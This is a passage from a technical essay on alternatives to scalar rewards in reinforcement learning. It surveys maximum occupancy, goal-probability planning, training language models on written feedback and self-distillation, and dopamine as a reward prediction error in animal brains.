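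Da Costa and colleagues prove that standard active inference has this weakness, since it is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A newer form, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step given what it has seen by then. It maximises reward over any finite number of steps, provided that $\beta$ is in the limit, the agent knows how the environment works and its beliefs about the current state are exact. Practical versions approximate those beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments in which active inference matched or beat reinforcement learning, particularly in changeable environments, but they consider it an open question whether active inference can scale to the problems that reinforcement learning handles today.

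### Staying alive to keep moving

According to the maximum occupancy principle, agents don't move about to collect food and other rewards but collect them so that they can keep moving. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to make their future paths as varied as possible. They measure the variety by entropy, and prove that no other measure meets a few natural conditions, such as adding up over time. In the simplest version, which counts only the variety of the agent's actions, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

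$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathrm{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

This is the entropy bonus that many reinforcement learning algorithms add to the reward, with the reward itself removed. The value under the best policy satisfies

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]},$$

and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum.

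On open floor with five actions and a discount of 0.9, every state has a value of $\log 5 / (1 - 0.9)$, or about 16.1. A dead agent can only stay dead, so its entropy and its value are zero. If one of the five actions leads over a cliff and the other four lead back to open floor, the agent takes the fatal one about once in eight million choices. No one has to add a penalty for dying, because a dead agent can't vary its actions.

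Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in simulated worlds where an agent could run out of energy. In a building of four rooms with a little food in each, the agent roamed through all four when it had energy to spare and went straight for food when it was running low. A second agent was rewarded for eating and made to take enough random actions to match the first agent's survival. It spent most of its time near one food source. In a game of cat and mouse, the mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time.

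In the largest test, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic and a reward of zero throughout. It learned to stay on its feet and walk about, and it sometimes jumped and spun. A robot rewarded for staying alive mostly stood still. However, the researchers ended a run if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. Since the end of a run has a value of zero, this rule determined what the robot learned to avoid. If lying down hadn't ended the run, the robot would have had less reason to learn to stand.

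A fuller version of the principle also rewards unpredictable changes in the state. In one test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time when the pet's movements had no weight, and nearly always when they had as much weight as the agent's own actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would value any source of randomness in the same way. Some of their agents, at least when they gave little weight to the distant future, were drawn to a room where their movements had random results, whereas an empowerment agent would avoid such a room.

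No Markov reward is equivalent to this goal, because the entropy depends on the policy. If two actions lead to the same place, the agent strictly prefers choosing between them at random to always taking either one, but a Markov reward can't rank a random mixture above both of the actions it mixes.

### Three principles in one grid

Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, ran all three kinds of agent on a grid and on a cart that balances a pole. The empowerment and free energy agents settled into a small range of states and actions, while the maximum occupancy agent kept exploring the grid and swung the pole about. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues later proved that, in one deterministic setting, an active inference agent acts exactly like an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive. Each plan there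 leads to a single known state, so the risk is $-\log C(s)$, and $\log C$ acts as an ordinary reward.

The newest comparison, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), tested a maximum occupancy agent and an active inference agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a corner had any only by standing there. The active inference agent preferred all states equally except running out of energy, and it settled near one corner. As the researchers made its choices less random, it survived longer but covered less ground. The entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7, equivalent to going from 15 equally visited cells to two. At the setting where it was about as random and as long-lived as the maximum occupancy agent, it travelled between the corners 3.8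 times per 1,000 steps, while the maximum occupancy agent did so 13.3 times.

The empowerment agent also stayed near one corner, but it could look only five steps ahead, and the corners are eight steps apart. Moreno-Bote, who helped develop maximum occupancy, co-wrote all these comparisons. They are based largely on how varied the agents' behaviour is, which is what maximum occupancy maximises. Someone who wanted a robot to survive would prefer the active inference agent at its more cautious settings. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote see similarities between active inference and maximum occupancy. Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, which they cite, treats both as ways of maximising entropy while staying alive and finds that they differ mainly in whether the requirement to stay alive is explicit.

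### Predicting where and when a plan ends

A drive to stay alive doesn't help an agent with a specific job to do. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, keep goals but argue for eliminating the reward function. In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6*, Ringstrom called value functions "scorecards" because they compress a detailed prediction into one number. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, for example, a value of 0.81 could mean a certain reward in two steps or a 90% chance of one in a single step. An agent with enough battery for only one more step needs to know which of these it faces.

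Ringstrom and Schrater replace the reward with two functions. One gives the probability $g$ that an action achieves the goal, and the other gives the probability $c$ that it breaks no constraint. The agent maximises its chance $\kappa$ of reaching the goal without breaking a constraint first:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \left[\, g\,c + (1-g)\,c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, \kappa(x') \right].$$

If several actions are equally likely to succeed, it takes the quickest. It then records the probability $\eta(y, t \mid x)$ that this sub-policy, starting at $x$, will succeed at $y$ after $t$ steps, and keeps a similar record of failures. To predict the result of running one sub-policy after another, it combines their records:

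$$\eta_{12}(z, t \mid x) = \sum_{y,\,t_1} \eta_1(y, t_1 \mid x)\; \eta_2(z, t - t_1 \mid y).$$

Suppose that fetching a key takes four steps with probability 0.6 and six steps with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails. Getting from the key to a door takes five steps and works 90% of the time. The agent will reach the door after nine steps with probability 0.54 and after 11 steps with probability 0.27. If it has enough water for ten steps, its chance of success is 54%. If it drinks first and has enough for 12, the chance is 81%. The agent can calculate this from the same records without relearning anything.

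Ringstrom and Schrater illustrate the theory with a honey badger on a grid that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain pass, and drink often enough to stay alive. The problem combines the animal's position with its water level and three yes-or-no facts about its progress. They also model a task in which an animal must complete several laps to get food. They argue that their method could handle far larger problems, such as the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, because the agent can store its predictions for each part of the world separately. But the honey badger's world is much simpler than that game, and the equations assume the agent already has a model of how its world works.

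The equation for $\kappa$ has the same form as the recursion of Bowling and colleagues, with $g\,c$ as the reward and $(1-g)\,c$ as a discount that varies from step to step. Maximising the chance of success is therefore equivalent to maximising a Markov reward. Only the preference for speed can't be expressed this way, because it breaks ties between plans that are equally likely to succeed, and a single number can't capture such a strict order of priorities. Ringstrom and Schrater's best argument is therefore about what the agent should store. An agent needs to know when and where plans will end in order to combine them, and a value function discards this information.

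### Choosing a task

Ringstrom's agent still needs a source of goals, and he proposes empowerment in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*. In his talk, he gave the example of someone who loses a passport and panics. On his account, the person panics because they have suddenly lost possible futures, such as travelling or getting home, not because they have received a negative reward.

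The talk was part of a debate series that Hadi Vafaii organised in 2025 and 2026 at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley. Sensorimotor AI describes the final session, where Fritz Sommer objected that empowerment is "too compulsive" to be a general principle. He argued that someone balancing a pole wants it to stay still, so their actions convey little information about what they will sense. Ringstrom replied that empowerment is the only information-based measure he knows that explains how things become valuable in context. He added that without it, an agent has competing values and no principled way to weigh them. Sommer accepted that empowerment matters in some situations, but not in all.

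Empowerment agents keep a pole upright in simulations, so Sommer's example is a weaker objection than it seems. Small pushes make the most difference when the pole is upright, because it can fall either way. But the agent balances the pole to keep its options open, whereas a person may simply want it balanced. The corkscrew example shows the problem more clearly. An agent with a corkscrew and a sealed bottle can choose whether the bottle will be open or sealed in a minute. It loses that choice once it opens the bottle, so an agent that maximised only empowerment would have a reason never to drink the wine. Salge and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting their hypothesis to behaviour "in absence of specific goals".

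Another participant, Eli Sennesh, wanted to "abolish the value function". In Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1*, he proposed that agents minimise their distance from an optimal trajectory instead of maximising reward. Mathematically, this changes little, since an agent can treat the negative of the distance as a reward. Sennesh's main objection was that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves that a coherent agent has some utility function but doesn't identify anything an experimenter can measure. He preferred quantities with physical units, such as the energy a foraging animal gains per minute. When Vafaii remarked that this sounded like a value function, Sennesh cheerfully admitted to hypocrisy and said he objected only to values without a physical meaning.

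When Vafaii suggested that every participant's theory minimises some kind of prediction error, Sennesh answered that any stable system can be described as moving downhill on some function, and that the hard part is finding out which. This answer also weakens the objection that all these theories still maximise or minimise a scalar. For someone building an agent, the harder question is where its task comes from. Active inference requires the designer to specify the preferred distribution, which can be as hard as writing a reward. Empowerment and maximum occupancy need no such distribution, but they also don't give the agent a specific task.

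At the end of the series, the participants designed an imaginary Mars rover, and most of them added one component. They gave it empowerment, limits on its resources, sensors for its own temperature and battery, the ability to reason about time, and practice in a good simulation. Sensorimotor AI's account concludes that the rover would survive but "doesn't yet know what to do". It would have good reasons to keep its battery charged and stay out of craters, but no reason to collect rocks.

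## Learning from written feedback

If the rover came back with sand, its operators could tell it that they had wanted rocks. Most of the agents described so far couldn't use that remark until somebody turned it into a number, but a language model takes text as input. Researchers have therefore tried to train language models directly on criticism and error messages, and some argue that this makes a scalar reward unnecessary.

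### The information in a pass or a fail

A language model that practises maths or programming usually receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe this as a single bit of information per attempt. One bit is the most that such a reward can convey. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt provides on average

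$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%, because a failure was nearly certain beforehand. The model needs about 12 attempts at the harder problem to get as much information as it gets from one attempt at a problem it solves half the time.

Text can be much more specific than a scalar reward. When a program fails, the error message may report a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) points out that a scalar also hides differences between answers. A critic might give 0.8 both to a correct answer that repeats itself and to a compact one full of typos, although they need different corrections.

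### Comparing answers within a group

The usual way to train on such rewards is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer then has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a proof goes wrong only in its last line, training makes the correct lines before it less likely too.

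To reuse a batch of answers for several updates, GRPO compares each token's present probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If $w$ is the ratio of the two, training maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(w A_i,\; \text{clip}(w, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $w$ within the given limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely, which keeps any one batch from changing the model too much.

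The method works poorly on hard questions. If every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. At a success rate of 1%, this happens to a group of eight with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. On average, the model writes about 13 groups, or just over 100 answers, for each group that changes it. The same problem occurs at a success rate of 99%, because every answer succeeds in about 92% of groups.

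### Asking for a good result

An agent can also learn from its failures without maximising a return. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes the desired return as an input and outputs an action. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to recorded runs with the Decision Transformer. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the return still to come and the earlier states and actions.

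For the agent with two buttons, runs in the records with a return of 0.5 would begin with the left button, and runs with a return of 0.81 would begin with the right one. After training, the user asks for 0.81 and the agent presses the right button. A poor run is still a correct example of how to get a poor return, so the program can use all its data, much as hindsight relabelling does.

However, conditioning on a return can lead an agent to repeat actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded run with a return of 1 used the second button, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 presses that button and gets 0.1 on average. These methods also need somebody to supply the returns, although they use them only as labels.

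Luo and colleagues replaced the return with a written comment. A language model answers an instruction $x$ with a response $o$, and a critic writes a comment $c$ on the response. The model then trains by ordinary supervised learning to produce $o$ when given both $x$ and $c$. It trains the same way on praised and criticised responses, because a bad response still shows the model what a critic would call, for example, incoherent. A user who wants a good answer puts a favourable comment before the question.

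With enough data, the trained policy approaches

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x,o)$ is the probability that the critic would write $c$ about that response. Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the answers with that comment, $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or 69%, are right, so the trained model is right 69% of the time when given the comment.

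Luo and colleagues prove that this policy also maximises the RLHF objective with a KL weight of 1 and a reward of $\log p(c^+ \mid x,o)$, the log-probability of the favourable comment $c^+$. The program can't calculate this reward because it can only collect comments from the critic, but supervised learning reaches the same policy without it.

A second stage repeats the process with the model's own answers. The model writes answers conditioned on a favourable comment, the critic comments on them, and the model trains on each answer together with the comment the critic actually gave. In the ideal case, a second round would raise the success rate in the example from 69% to 95%.

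### Results with favourable comments

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, using comments from GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. After the first stage, the average score on five maths benchmarks was 28.8%, compared with 27.0% for the original model and 30.4% for a model trained only on correct answers. The second stage raised it to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, which used scores from the same critic. On three tests of general reasoning, the method scored 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based method.

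The comments controlled the model's answers. On one maths benchmark, the model got 68.5% right when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given one that described the answer as incoherent and incomplete. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of answers contained code. Short, casual comments in the style of ordinary users worked somewhat less well than a reviewer's comments, averaging 32.8% rather than 35.3% under otherwise equal conditions.

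In the second stage, the model wrote short answers, received comments praising them as concise, and learned from these comments to write even shorter ones. This made training unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

Luo and colleagues say their method needs no verifier, no conversion to scalars and no filtering of data, but their experiments made limited use of all three. In the first stage, they dropped questions that the model always or never answered correctly, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They also used the critic's scalar scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. The training formula contains no reward, but the experiments don't show how well the method would work without any scoring.

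*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models taught to fit their answers to comments may learn to follow any criticism, even when it is wrong.

### Rereading an attempt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses feedback to identify which parts of an answer were at fault. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In the paper's method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains the feedback.

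Training proceeds as follows:

1. The student writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. If another answer in the same group succeeded, the teacher's prompt includes it as a sample solution.
3. The program runs the student's original answer through the teacher and records the probability of every possible next token at each position. The teacher doesn't write a new answer.
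4. The student's probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left[\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed when it computes the gradient. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

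In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes code whose range ends at "n + 1", and the user replies, "Don't include n." With this reply in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the tokens that made the range too long, while the probabilities of most other tokens stay almost the same.

Suppose that, after "n", the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. Hübotter and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss is a policy gradient in which each possible token $v$ at position $t$ has the advantage

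$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)},$$

where $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p_t(v)$ is the student's. The advantage is $\log(0.2/0.9)$, or about −1.5, for "+ 1" and $\log(0.8/0.1)$, or about +2.1, for the bracket. The bracket becomes more likely although the student never wrote it. A reward for the whole answer could only have made "+ 1" less likely, along with everything else in the answer.

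The teacher improves along with the student, but it has to change slowly. When the teacher was always the latest version of the model, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 50.6% with one that could change only slightly from its starting point.

### Programming, science and single hard problems

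The main test gave Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers.

Part of the gain came from the text and part from judging each token separately. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer, it still beat GRPO, but by less. In runs of up to 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the teacher received only error messages and test results, 42.6% when it received only the model's own successful answers, and 48.3% when it received both. The test output was therefore most useful when the teacher also had a correct solution to compare with, and finding one required a pass-or-fail result.

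SDPO can also run without written feedback, by showing the teacher only successful answers. In this form, it averaged 70.2% across science questions and tasks that required calling software tools, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. SDPO did worse than GRPO in biology. SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's, which often contained filler such as "Hmm" and "Wait" or repeated a calculation.

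The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding GRPO's advantage estimates to the method helped a small model but slightly hurt larger ones.

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to search for the solution to one problem at a time. They chose nine problems so hard that the original model, given 64 attempts, found a solution less than 3% of the time, so fewer than one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. GRPO would learn nothing from almost every group of answers, but SDPO can learn from the error messages after each failure. Within 2,750 attempts it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for a model that kept the earlier feedback in its prompt.

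After 321 attempts, the method solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved. On most of the hard problems, the teacher couldn't write a correct answer at the start, even with feedback. But it could still identify enough of the errors in each attempt for the model to improve step by step.

### Revising the answer and predicting the critique

Song and colleagues train on the improved answer that a model writes after receiving a critique. The model makes a first attempt $y_0$ at a prompt $x_0$, a critic comments on it, and the model writes a revision $y_1$. Training then makes the revision more likely as a reply to the original prompt alone, because users want a good answer at the first try. The update follows

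$$\big(R(y_1) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0),$$

where $R$ is a scalar reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. The choice of baseline matters. If two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are, a baseline taken from the revisions would make every advantage zero, although the model still has much to learn. With the first attempts as the baseline, each revision has an advantage of 0.75.

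Their second method adds another task to ordinary reinforcement learning: the model must predict what the critic will write about its answer. This gives it something to learn from every failure, including those in groups that fail entirely. These are some of the scores for first attempts by a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

| Task | GRPO | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
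|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, a maths benchmark | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Putting the critiques in the prompt during reinforcement learning did little on its own to improve first attempts on most tasks. The content of the critiques also mattered, since training on revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, so its comments could also pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacked. Both methods keep a scalar reward and use text to speed up learning from it.

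### Problems the model hasn't practised

A weakness in SDPO's programming result became clear in October 2026. The model was evaluated on the same 131 problems it had trained on, although training used only half of each problem's tests and the final evaluation used all of them. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

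| Model | SDPO, practised problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The original finding did hold at roughly the original run length. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the practised problems, including on tests the model hadn't trained with. On both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on these problems after about 160 steps. SDPO also left the model with fewer different ways of solving each problem, which suggests that the model had memorised solutions.

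In science and tool use, where Hübotter and colleagues had kept separate test questions, SDPO and GRPO did about equally well after 200 steps, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. After training on tool use, average accuracy on the other subjects rose slightly with SDPO and fell slightly with GRPO.

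These results don't undermine the search for solutions to single hard problems. Memorising the solution to a practised problem is a failure if the aim is to solve new ones, but in that search the researchers wanted a solution to the practised problem itself.

### A teacher that knows too much

Self-distillation can go wrong because the teacher has information that the student will never have. Suppose the student can't tell whether the answer to a question is B or D, but the teacher's prompt contains the answer, B. The teacher is confident about B, and the student can match that confidence only by memorising the answer. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports a proof by Yang and colleagues that this gap can't disappear, however large the model is. Early in training the useful part of the signal dominates, but later the student increasingly learns links between particular questions and their answers. This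 would explain why SDPO's accuracy often peaks early and then declines.

The student may also copy the teacher's confidence. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model 100 difficult maths problems. Without help, it scored 30% and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including about 180 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution in its prompt, it scored 98% and wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer, including nine such expressions.

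Training the model on 800 of its own correct answers made little difference when it had written them without help, but reduced its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 55% to 20% when it had written them with the solution in view. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the answer, and it no longer stopped to question doubtful steps. SDPO with full solutions reduced accuracy on the same competition by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. SDPO did less harm when the teacher's prompt was less informative.

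Hübotter and colleagues had counted shorter answers among SDPO's strengths. Both findings can be right, because the chemistry questions resembled one another much more than maths problems do. Kim and colleagues argue that a confident, concise style works when the test questions resemble the practice questions, and that expressing doubt helps with unfamiliar questions.

Adhinarta and colleagues found that a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), made hardly any use of the reference solutions given to its teacher. The teacher reasons at length about each maths problem, while the student answers directly. Qwen3-8B, tested with long reasoning switched on, averaged 65.0% after training with the right solutions, 65.1% with solutions to different problems and 65.3% with none. With long reasoning switched off, OPSD produced large gains, but these came from the student imitating the teacher's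 long reasoning.

An ideal teacher would be the best policy from the derivation of DPO, with the student as the reference. The log-ratio between the two would then be the reward, rescaled and shifted, so the student would move in the same direction as under a policy gradient. Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of SDPO's updates with the policy gradient on new programming problems, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored −0.17 and GRPO scored +0.12. SDPO's updates pointed in the wrong direction very consistently from one run to the next.

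Robert and Qader (2026) review this kind of training for maths in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and identify its main failure as a loss of variety in the model's reasoning. They also give reasons to distrust small differences in scores. An AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over three points, and two runs of the same model can differ by 15 points. On Qwen models, even random rewards can raise scores. Luo and colleagues tested a Qwen model, partly on AIME, so their 0.3-point lead over GRPO is best read as a tie.

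### Who makes the judgement

In SDPO, the judge is the model itself with the feedback in its prompt, and its verdict is numerical. The program calculates an advantage for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, plus one for all the rest, so an answer of 500 tokens receives about 50,000 numbers. GRPO gives it one. Hübotter and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and a reward for each token of

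$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}).$$

Like DPO's implicit reward, this is a training score that no designer supplies. It also changes during training as the teacher changes.

The score depends on how well the model can interpret the feedback. If the model can't interpret an error message, adding the message to its prompt doesn't change its probabilities, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the feedback is wrong and the model follows it, the advantages favour the wrong tokens, and the loss includes no check on whether the feedback is true. A pass-or-fail reward contains much less information, but a program with good tests can calculate it correctly even when the model can't identify why it failed.

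Most of the results depend on some supplied score. Song and colleagues use a reward in every update, and Luo and colleagues used scores to choose their data. The clearest exception is the search for solutions to single hard problems. Until the first success, the model learned only from error messages and failed tests, and a pass-or-fail reward would have been zero on every attempt. Ending the search still required the program to recognise a correct solution.

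The tests also defined the goal. For programming and maths, a reward of 1 for a correct answer ranks policies exactly as the designer does, so written feedback changes how the agent learns without adding to the goals it can pursue. Written feedback could matter more where no test exists, as when a user replies that an email sounds too formal. Adhinarta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have begun to apply self-distillation to conversations with users, which their own experiments didn't cover.

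## What brains use as a teaching signal

Animals also learn by trial and error, but nobody writes tests or rewards for them. A rat that finds food behind a door goes back to that door. If rats learn as reinforcement learning agents do, something in their brains must turn the food into a number. Neuroscientists have looked for this number mainly in the midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that can strengthen or weaken connections between other neurons.

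### The reward prediction error

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn values by comparing what the agent expected with what happened. If the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the difference is

$$\delta = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s).$$

This is the reward prediction error. If it is positive, things went better than expected, and the algorithm raises its estimate of $v(s)$. The error can also replace the advantage in a policy-gradient update.

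In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that matched this formula. In the experiment, a light flashed before a monkey received a bit of apple or juice, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. The table compares the recordings with the formula, using a discount of 1 and a reward of 1 for the juice.

| Event | Firing of the neurons | Prediction error |
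|---|---|---|
| Light, before training | no change | 0 |
| Juice, before training | increases | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Light, after training | increases | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice, after training | little change | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| No juice, after training | decreases | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Other teams later found the same pattern in rodents. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) summarises experiments that used light to switch these neurons on and off, a technique called optogenetics. Activating the neurons after an action can make an animal repeat it, and inhibiting them can stop natural rewards from reinforcing behaviour.

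On this account, the brain computes a training score. No designer supplies it, but evolution has largely determined which events count as rewards.

### A common currency

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty may have to choose between a path to food and a path to water. According to the common currency hypothesis, the brain makes such choices by putting all options on one scale of value. Michael DeWeese defended this hypothesis at the journal club on Abel's paper.

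*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) reviews work suggesting that the dopamine signal combines a reward's type, amount, probability and delay into one value. Dopamine neurons are also relatively few, and each branches over a large area, as one would expect if they broadcast a single signal.

*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) tested whether the dopamine signal follows the scale that animals use when they choose. The researchers used monkeys' choices between gambles to work out the utility of each amount of juice, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof does. They then compared two gambles that both averaged 0.65 ml. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml with equal chances, and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml with equal chances. A learning algorithm that received the monkeys' dopamine responses as its rewards valued the second gamble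 more highly, in line with the utilities from the monkeys' choices.

This is good evidence that dopamine responses follow utility and not just the volume of juice. But the reward in both gambles was juice, so the comparison doesn't show that juice, warmth and company share one scale.

### Errors divided among features

The simplest form of the classic account predicts that all dopamine neurons carry the same error. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues tested this in 2019 with mice in a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right of a corridor, and a mouse earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. The researchers used a microscope to record about 300 individual dopamine neurons. As the mouse moved down the corridor, some neurons responded to towers on one side, and others responded to the mouse's position or movements. When the water came, most of the neurons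 responded alike.

Witten's colleague Nathaniel Daw had expected the classic model to explain the data, and told The Transmitter that he had been "so blinded". In 2024 the group proposed that each neuron computes the error for only some features of the situation. If the total value is a sum of contributions from $N$ features, $v = \sum_i v_i$, the error in channel $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + \gamma v_i(s') - v_i(s),$$

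and the errors add up to the ordinary $\delta$.

Suppose one channel tracks towers, another tracks position, and the discount factor is 1. When a new tower appears, the tower channel's value rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while the position channel's value falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The errors are +0.2 and −0.1, which sum to +0.1, the change in total value. If the run then ends with a reward of 1, the errors are 0 and +0.4. Without the reward, they would be −0.5 and −0.1. The reward therefore adds 0.5 to each channel's error, which is why neurons that respond differently in the corridor can respond alike to water.

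The model also predicts that a neuron's response to a tower depends on how the tower changes the mouse's chance of choosing correctly. The group found that neurons tuned to towers on one side responded much more strongly when that side already had more towers and another one would make a correct choice more likely.

These findings contradict the idea that every neuron broadcasts the same scalar, but the model still uses a scalar, which it divides among neurons. Researchers still dispute how well the model fits the data. Joshua Dudman, who has proposed a rival account of dopamine, says that it matches the data qualitatively but not quantitatively. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual dopamine signals that fit the model, but notes that they could instead come from the superior colliculus, a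 region that helps direct the eyes and head.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The classic error also compares each reward with a single expectation, the average. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that different neurons use different expectations, some above the average and some below.

This happens automatically if neurons weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A channel multiplies positive errors by $\alpha^+$ and negative ones by $\alpha^-$. Its prediction $V$ stops changing when the two kinds of error balance:

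$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^+(1 - V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^- V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\alpha^+}{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-}.$$

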